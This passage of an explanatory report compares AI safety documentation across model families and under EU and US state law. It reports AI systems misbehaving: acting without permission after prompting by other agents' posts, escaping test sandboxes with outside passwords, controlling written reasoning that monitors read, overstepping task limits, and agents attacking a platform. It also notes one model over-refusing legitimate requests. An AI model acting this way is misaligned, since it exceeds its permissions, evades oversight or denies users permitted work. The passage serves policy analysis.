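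The risks also don't rise or fall consistently with a model's price or size. Astra is by far the best of the three at building attacks on software, so its report would overstate that danger for the others. Luna resisted cybersecurity jailbreaks better than Sol did, possibly because it refuses more requests in general, including legitimate ones. In the message board test, a model came across posts, apparently from other AI agents, that encouraged it to do something it had no permission to do. Sol did it in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while neither the larger nor the smaller model did it at all.

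OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that can control that reasoning could, in principle, hide things from them. To test for this control, OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters, and counted how often they managed it. Astra, the flagship, succeeded far more often than Sol, which makes it the more worrying model on this risk.

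A cheaper model can still be dangerous. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Sol scored 50.6% and Luna 49.1%, both above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of High capability. Both models scored below the indicator level on two of the other three biology tests, but OpenAI still treated them as High.

Even a result that seems to favour the small model may need a second look. The GPT-5 card includes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer to 40% of them, gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26% and gpt-5-thinking-nano to 31%, so the smaller models look more reliable. But they also gave far fewer right answers: 22% for mini and 11% for nano, against 55% for the full model. They seem to have declined more than half of the questions. The share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did try is

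wrong ÷ (right + wrong)

which comes to 42% for gpt-5-thinking, 54% for mini and 74% for nano. A help desk that switched to nano on the strength of its lower error rate would find that most of the factual answers it did give, at least to questions like these, were wrong.

Successive versions of one model can differ more than separate models in the same family. Anthropic tested several Claude models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A customer still using Mythos 5 who relied on the report for Mythos 5.2 would greatly underestimate this risk, although the names suggest only a minor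 revision.

Google reports a similar jump over only two weeks. Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, and serious alerts about misaligned behaviour in Google's internal coding work fell by nearly 80%, according to The New Indian Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon with focus on coding, cybersecurity*. Yet Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that both models have the same layers of safety measures. The changes are improvements, but Argon was the model available to the public when Google announced them.

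### The case for one shared report

Still, not every model needs its own 200-page document. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so two full reports would mostly repeat each other. For the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos and said that Fable's level "will be similar" because the underlying model was the same. That inference is sensible for the model's tendencies, such as how often it deceives people, but not for the filters, which also change between versions. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic says the protection is just as strong.

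OpenAI's appendix on dots gives some direct evidence on how well results carry over when only the product changes. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, but they work for long periods and act without waiting for instructions. OpenAI repeated several of its Astra tests on dots and mostly got similar results. For instance, filters blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking requests to dots, against 85% in OpenAI's coding product. A test written for long-running work revealed a new problem. Each dot did a first task, then a series of related ones, then a final task, and OpenAI checked whether it had stayed within what each task allowed. Reviewers flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of cases with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. A shared report meant that OpenAI didn't have to repeat every test, but it still needed an extra one for how dots differ from a chatbot.

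The best argument for a shared report is that it lets readers compare models. Astra, Sol and Luna appear side by side in the same tables, so a buyer can see what they would lose by choosing a cheaper model. OpenAI changed five of its alignment tests between the launches of Astra and Sol, and it reran them on Astra so that the new scores would be comparable. Developers are less likely to do this when they write separate reports months apart. Anthropic's summaries of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku cover such different subjects that a similar table would have large gaps.

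A shared report can also make a difference between models easier to find. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research, and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes both judgements from the same passage of the card. Sol is close to Astra elsewhere, scoring within half a point of it on one demanding coding test, so readers might otherwise have assumed that the two had the same rating.

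The main danger is that a report on a model family will focus on the flagship. The GPT-6 card opens with a seven-point safety overview that covers only Astra, the flagship, and doesn't give separate results for Sol and Luna until section 11. A buyer who reads only the beginning will conclude that "GPT-6" resists jailbreaks very well, which is much less true of Luna.

Regulators have started to deal with related models, through an EU allowance for similar ones and American state laws whose requirements depend on whether a developer has "substantially modified" a model. For any such rule to work, developers would have to say when they are relying on another model's results, and why. The GPT-6 card gives one good explanation and one bad one. OpenAI did not run its most demanding biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones, which readers can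 check against the published scores. It also left Luna out of the test of control over written reasoning, "in line with previous system cards", but this means only that OpenAI hadn't tested the earlier small models either.

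## The European Union's documentation form and model report

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including small ones, and also requires a risk assessment for the most powerful models. Most of this paperwork goes to regulators and business customers, so the public sees little of it.

### Two layers of duty

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so small commercial chatbots such as Haiku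 almost certainly qualify. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

The European Union's *Article 53* sets out the duties for all these models. A developer must keep technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

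Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file for regulators, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the file for downstream providers. Annex XI lets the contents vary with "the size and risk profile of the model", so the EU's coverage is close to uniform, but a small model's file can be much thinner than a flagship's. Developers of free open-source models can skip both files unless the model has systemic risk.

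Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can seek an exemption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept good safeguards as grounds for one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

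That threshold is becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. This partly helps those who want wider disclosure, because an old threshold covers more mid-sized models.

The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing is voluntary. Signatories get simpler supervision, since the Commission will mainly check whether they follow the code. Other companies have to show that they comply in some other way and can expect more requests for information. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but under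 the Commission's guidelines, only formal European standards provide that.

### The Model Documentation Form

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* can record everything on one template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The form has eight parts, and ticks beside each item show who may receive it.

| Part | What downstream providers receive | What only regulators can request |
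|---|---|---|
| General information | Developer, model and version names, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Evidence of authenticity |
| Model properties | Architecture in about 20 words, types of input and output, size as a range | Design choices, a more exact size |
| Distribution and licences | How to get the model, type of licence | Links to each channel and licence |
| Use | Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable products, technical requirements | Nothing more |
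| Training process | Nothing | Main stages, reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types, broad sources, how the developer processed it | Amount, selection methods, checks for illegal content and bias |
| Computing power | Nothing | Training time and computation |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy for training, computation for a sample task |

The precision of some answers also depends on who receives them. If a model has 73 billion parameters, the AI Office can ask for the figure to two significant digits, but national authorities and downstream providers learn only that it is between 50 and 100 billion. Anthropic's public summaries give less detail than this range about Haiku's size.

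Filling in the form shouldn't take a large developer long. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, a small fraction of a modern system card.

The form is short partly because it omits so much about safety. It has no field for test scores, known weaknesses or safeguards, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. The 2018 model card was built around test results for different groups of people, whereas this form is mostly about how the developer made the model and how customers may use it. A company could read every line it is allowed to see and still not learn that Haiku 5.5 is easier to hijack with hidden instructions than Opus 5.5.

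Downstream providers can ask for more information about a model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories must answer reasonable requests within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. This right mainly helps companies that already suspect a problem.

Signatories must update the documentation when the facts change, including when they release a new version, and keep old editions for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could therefore compare what a developer had on file before and after an accident.

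The public gets almost none of this information. Signatories must publish contact details for requests, and the European Commission's transparency chapter encourages them to consider publishing more. The summary of training content is the only document about the model itself that Article 53 requires to be public. Even the AI Office doesn't receive the forms automatically. It must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for items it strictly needs.

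### The Model Report

Test results and safeguards belong in the Model Report, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires only for models with systemic risk. Its required contents are much closer to those of a system card:

- **The model:** how the developer built it, how people use it, how its versions differ in risks and safeguards, and the principles and system prompt it should follow.
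- **The decision to release:** why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would change its mind.
- **Risks and tests:** all relevant results, how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each.
- **Protections:** the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures against theft of the model.
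- **Plans:** how the developer expects to improve its models over the next six months.
- **Outside views:** any available reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.
- **Wider changes:** developments that affect how everyone should manage these risks, such as reasoning that people find harder to read.

The requirement to state what would change the decision improves on current practice. It would address Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology decision on Mythos 5.2, although only the AI Office has to see the answer.

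Every report must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other systemic risks, but everyday failings such as prompt injection or bad answers to customers could easily fall outside the assessment. Developers must set limits for acceptable risk in advance, but they choose those limits themselves, as CSET points out. Some developers' safety policies allow them to go beyond their limits if a competitor releases something dangerous. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

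A developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the EU market, redacting only what national security law requires. The Office can allow a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, about as long as Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the developer must first send an interim report that justifies the release.

Developers must update the report when something seriously weakens that justification, such as a major incident, new tools or a better testing method. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or they will release a more capable model in less than a month. They must give the AI Office each update within five business days of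 confirming it, with a list of what changed and why.

The duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories publish a summary of the results and safeguards only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove commercially sensitive details. CSET criticises this for seriously limiting public scrutiny. By contrast, California, New York and Illinois require a public document.

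### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code has a shortcut for a model that poses no more risk than one the developer has already assessed. The European Commission's safety chapter calls the new model "similarly safe or safer" and the older one the "safe reference model". The comparison is made separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- **No new kind of danger:** the developer doesn't foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario".
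- **No greater ability:** its scores on general and risk-specific tests are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
- **No other reason for concern:** the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models released before the chapter was published in July 2025 are exempt if there is no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is assumed under the code if the developer built the model itself.

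| Duty | Effect of qualifying |
|---|---|
| Model Report to the AI Office | Still due, with reasons why the model qualifies |
| The developer's own tests | Still due, though it need not repeat earlier work that remains valid |
| Independent testing before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Six-monthly report update | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
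| Public summary | Not required |

If OpenAI wanted to use GPT-6 Astra as the reference for GPT-6 Luna, Luna would probably qualify on cyberattack risk, since it is much worse than Astra at building cyberattacks and resists cybersecurity jailbreaks almost as often.

Biology is harder because Luna could score below Astra on every test of biological knowledge and still be easier to misuse. Severe biology jailbreaks work on Luna far more often. Those jailbreak results alone would not support the shortcut, so OpenAI would have to show that its filters make up for Luna's weaker refusals, or that Luna's help is worth so much less to an attacker that the difference doesn't matter.

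GPT-6 Sol would have trouble meeting the rule on loss of control, because it sometimes took the unauthorised action in the message board test and Astra never did. Luna never took the action either, but OpenAI didn't test Luna's control over its written reasoning. The rule refers only to "known differences", which gives developers a slight incentive not to look for them. The code limits this problem by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and by still requiring developers to test the smaller model.

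The biggest effect on a small model may be the loss of its public summary. Its developer could file a full report in Brussels and publish nothing about the model on its own website. The model could also qualify on all four compulsory risks while resisting prompt injection less well than the flagship, and prompt injection matters more than those risks to most of the businesses that buy the model.

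If the reference model stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work that the shortcut let it skip.

### When a version counts as a new model

Developers need the shortcut only if the sibling is a separate model. The European Commission's guidelines treat a large pretraining run and everything the same developer later makes from it as one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are therefore two versions of one model. If Haiku 5.5 had its own large pretraining run, it is a separate model and needs its own file, but if Anthropic made it from a bigger Claude model, it may be only another version of that model. Anthropic's public summaries don't show which is the case.

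A company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). This threshold does not apply to the original developer, however much it changes its own model.

This saves duplication, but a flagship model's file could also cover versions that behave quite differently. The code handles this better for systemic risks than for ordinary documentation. A Model Report must describe how the versions differ, and the assessment must cover the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards and those that are "used widely". That would include a cheap version with millions of users. The Model Documentation Form requires the versions' names but has no separate place to compare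 them. Developers can also write one Model Report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

Distillation complicates the boundary further. The guidelines name it as one of the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. If the small model does count as separate, its developer need not include the computation that trained its teacher. Take an invented example: the teacher needed 10²⁶ operations, the student's own training took 4 × 10²⁴, and generating private practice answers for it took 3 × 10²⁴. The student's total is

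4 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁴ = 7 × 10²⁴

which is below 10²⁵. It would need ordinary documentation but no Model Report unless the Commission designated it, even if it had learned much of what its teacher knew about viruses.

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Because this extension covers a model's whole life, it also appears to apply to later versions from the same pretraining run.

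### Who signed, and what developers objected to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). GPAI Safeguards, a less authoritative website, also lists Amazon and IBM, and reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Chinese developers did not sign. Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). The Act still binds all of these companies, so xAI, which tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, has to meet the documentation duties in some other way.

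Companies had lobbied hard over the drafts. One industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to making developers describe "each step or stage" of training, which it said could expose trade secrets. It also argued that reporting every six months on whether developers were following their safety policies would take engineers away from safety work to produce "redundant documentation". It proposed that developers report instead when a model's risk changes substantially.

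The drafters responded mostly by changing the text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped the performance indicators and introduced the single form. In the final code, developers describe only the "main steps or stages" of training, and normally review their safety policies every 12 months. The six-monthly update now applies only to the Model Reports on their most capable models, with the exceptions already described. In their published statement, the drafters also defend the result as the product of "difficult trade-offs" and say they wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

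The industry's complaint about repetition was fair, and the final version addresses most of it. The objection about trade secrets is weaker, because the form's most sensitive answers go only to regulators, who must keep them confidential.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that a separate duty to disclose that chatbots are AI also took effect on August 2, 2026.

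Downstream providers can now complain to the Commission if a developer withholds information it owes them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as August 24. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the regulator, so the earlier date may well be when the letters arrived.

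Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It didn't name the developers, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission sent the second set to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

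The second set suggests that a legal duty to publish is not enough to get documents published. The summary is the easiest of these documents for an outsider to check, and the duty had been in force for a year. Some of the 30 may have had only older models, for which the deadline is 2027, but the AI Office still had to write to them to find out.

The Commission's tone hardened in September after OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The Commission declined to tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU.

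In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Arab48 cautions that the requests are not findings of wrongdoing. According to Mätzler's account, published on December 2, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

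## Transparency reports under California, New York and Illinois law

Companies that follow the EU's code send most of their safety paperwork to a regulator, but California requires them to publish some of it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and very similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The public gets more information than in Europe, but the transparency reports can be very short, and many small models probably don't need one.

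### Who must publish, and what

California's *SB 53* (2025, text from GovBuddy) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

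A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report has to be on its website by the time of release. Every frontier developer must give seven pieces of information:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
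- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

These disclosures are short, and none of them describes a risk. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their safety framework. The framework is a separate public document that only large developers must write. It covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

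The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have escaped the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge doesn't obviously fit any of these. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares the two regimes and shows that the definition also omits harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU code must assess. A large developer could therefore comply fully without reporting how often its model obeys hidden instructions in a web page or makes up facts.

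Developers can redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published nothing would break the law but face no penalty under the act.

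SB 53 would still have prevented some of the failures of 2025. Google could not have justified waiting three weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental, because the law treats any release to outsiders for use as deployment unless the release is mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have struggled to claim that exception for a model on its free tier. OpenAI could not have excused GPT-4.1 from reporting by saying it already sold a better model, because whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on the computing power used to train it.

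### What the legislature left open

The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act contains no standard form. It applies uniformly above a threshold and requires reports to cover a short list of subjects. Developers can choose their own headings, tests and level of detail, and a system card counts as a transparency report if it includes the required information. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier draft, called the approach "light-touch" and noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards. Companies that already published system cards probably had to change little.

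Readers also can't tell which models are above the threshold, because developers don't have to publish training computation and many keep it secret. Someone who finds no transparency report for a small model can't know whether the model is exempt or the company has broken the law. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

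The legislators did not define "substantially modified" either. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial changes, but they don't have to write a framework, so they need not disclose how they interpret the phrase.

The effect of these gaps depends on the kind of model.

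A large developer that releases a new flagship model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish the full report on the day of release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is far more detailed than SB 53 requires. A rival could probably comply with a few pages of summaries, and a buyer would have trouble comparing the two.

**A distilled model.** Here the answer may depend on how the developer made the model. Suppose a large model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer could make a smaller one by cutting away part of the network and training the rest for another 4 × 10²⁴ operations. SB 53 counts the original training as well as later modifications, so the total would be

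1.2 × 10²⁶ + 4 × 10²⁴ = 1.24 × 10²⁶

and the small model would need a report. But the developer could also train a new small network to imitate the large model's answers. In the invented example for the EU rules, that took 7 × 10²⁴ operations in all, which is only 7% of California's threshold. The new network is not obviously a modification of the old one, so it would probably need no report. The two small models could have the same price and much the same abilities, and a customer would have no idea why only one of them came with safety information.

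New York's legislators had considered this problem. A National Law Review account of the state's law describes a clause covering models made by "knowledge distillation", but the amended text has no such clause. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models behind the frontier might become dangerous, and that they might then need another law.

Whether a monthly update requires a new report depends almost entirely on the developer's framework. For example, a company might promise a new report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by more than 10 points, and each monthly update might add 4. If the company compares each version with the one before, it will never have to publish a new report, even though the score will rise by 48 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the third update will require a report. Both rules would look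 reasonable in a framework, and SB 53 allows either.

Some updates matter a lot to users without affecting catastrophic risk. Since the framework is about catastrophic risk, a developer could reasonably write it so that a change like OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-5's fast model would not count as substantial.

Changes to safeguards are also hard to classify. If Anthropic loosened only Fable 5.2's filters, it might say that it hadn't modified the model. But SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might be broad enough to include the filters.

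### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, does too.

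| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same |
| Contents | Seven basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | Same, but the regulator can require more | Same, but risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
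| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This helps explain why the required contents resemble a less detailed version of what the leading developers already published.

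New York's most important addition is the power to make rules. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and it can consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could probably prescribe a common template or define substantial modification without new legislation. The office must also register large developers, collect fees from them and review their incident reports.

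Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers collect the reports automatically, but it doesn't make the reports comparable, because two companies can publish data about different tests.

The annual audit is a bigger step, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of published documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

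An Illinois auditor could catch a developer that skipped a report its own framework required. But the auditor only checks compliance and does not have to test the model again, so a developer could get a clean audit by following a framework that defines substantial modification very loosely. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add outside verification in New York as well. Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

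Lawyers disagree about when Illinois developers must start publishing transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives January 1, 2028. The act sets that date for the safety framework and the audit but sets no separate date for the reports. The reporting duty may therefore begin when the rest of the law takes effect, which is January 2027 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The difference probably matters little in practice, because a large developer will already be publishing the same information for California.

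### Enforcing a document the company wrote

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be wrong, but waiting for certainty could leave the public unprotected. California therefore trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. The report's contributors think the state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. One of them now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and another now works at the AI developer Anthropic.

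The first public dispute over SB 53 centred on that question. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or undermining oversight, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

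OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had High hacking ability and could also work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for that long.

The argument was possible only because SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding. As Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer can now be fined for breaking promises in its framework that used to be voluntary. But the company still chooses the wording of those promises. Although courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If the state sued over an ambiguous promise, OpenAI could argue that its own reading was reasonable.

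This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a specific, demanding framework is much easier to violate than a vague one. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. State-written definitions of the main terms would remove much of the incentive to promise less.

False statements are easier to punish in principle. Developers must not make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, although they have a defence if they acted reasonably and in good faith. But false statements are hard to detect, because a reader of a two-paragraph summary can't see the tests behind it, so the state may depend on employees to report a problem. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger, and Kodama and Chen note that California law also protects other employees in the state who report violations.

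When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, it seems to have relied on laws older than SB 53. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accused the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state also accuses the company of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. Neither report mentions SB 53.

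There are plausible reasons for that choice. The attorney general wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests and develops its models, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 also sets a high bar for incidents that companies must report. Most of the qualifying types involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Developers also don't have to publish a transparency report on a model they are testing but haven't deployed. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential. The incidents that most alarmed the public in 2026 could therefore have happened without anything appearing in a transparency report.

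### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Developers may also challenge disclosure laws in court. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. AB 2013 has no computing threshold. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, and to substantial modifications of them, so it comes much closer than SB 53 to covering every model.

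xAI made two main arguments. One was that the law would destroy trade secrets, since training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the complaint. The other was that forcing a company to publish the information violated its right to free speech under the First Amendment.

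The usual test for the second argument comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. The lawyer had promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to say so. Under this test, a state can generally make a business disclose information about its product or service if

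- the information is purely factual and uncontroversial,
- the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and
- it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

If the required statement fails the first condition, the state faces a harder test. It must show at least that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

In response to xAI's challenge, California argued that AB 2013 requires only a high-level, factual description that helps consumers judge a product. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary and based on one company's evidence, so it doesn't settle whether AI disclosure laws in general are constitutional.

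SB 53 is less exposed to the trade secret argument because developers can redact their secrets. The compelled speech argument is weaker against disclosures of fact, such as a release date or a test score, than against assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly a matter of judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law because they made social media companies express views on contested subjects such as hate speech. SB 53 avoids some of this problem because it requires companies to summarise assessments they carried out under their own frameworks and doesn't tell them what to conclude.

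The same reasoning suggests that a law requiring developers to disclose results from uniform tests would be easier to defend than one requiring a uniform warning. A developer would struggle to argue that its own score is controversial, but it could well object to a state-written warning that its small customer-service model might help cause mass deaths.

### Proposals for stronger rules

California may soon set standards for AI developers instead of letting them set their own. The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16, 2026, recommends this change. Governor Newsom ordered the recommendations in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and licensed independent organisations would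 turn them into test procedures, test models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings.

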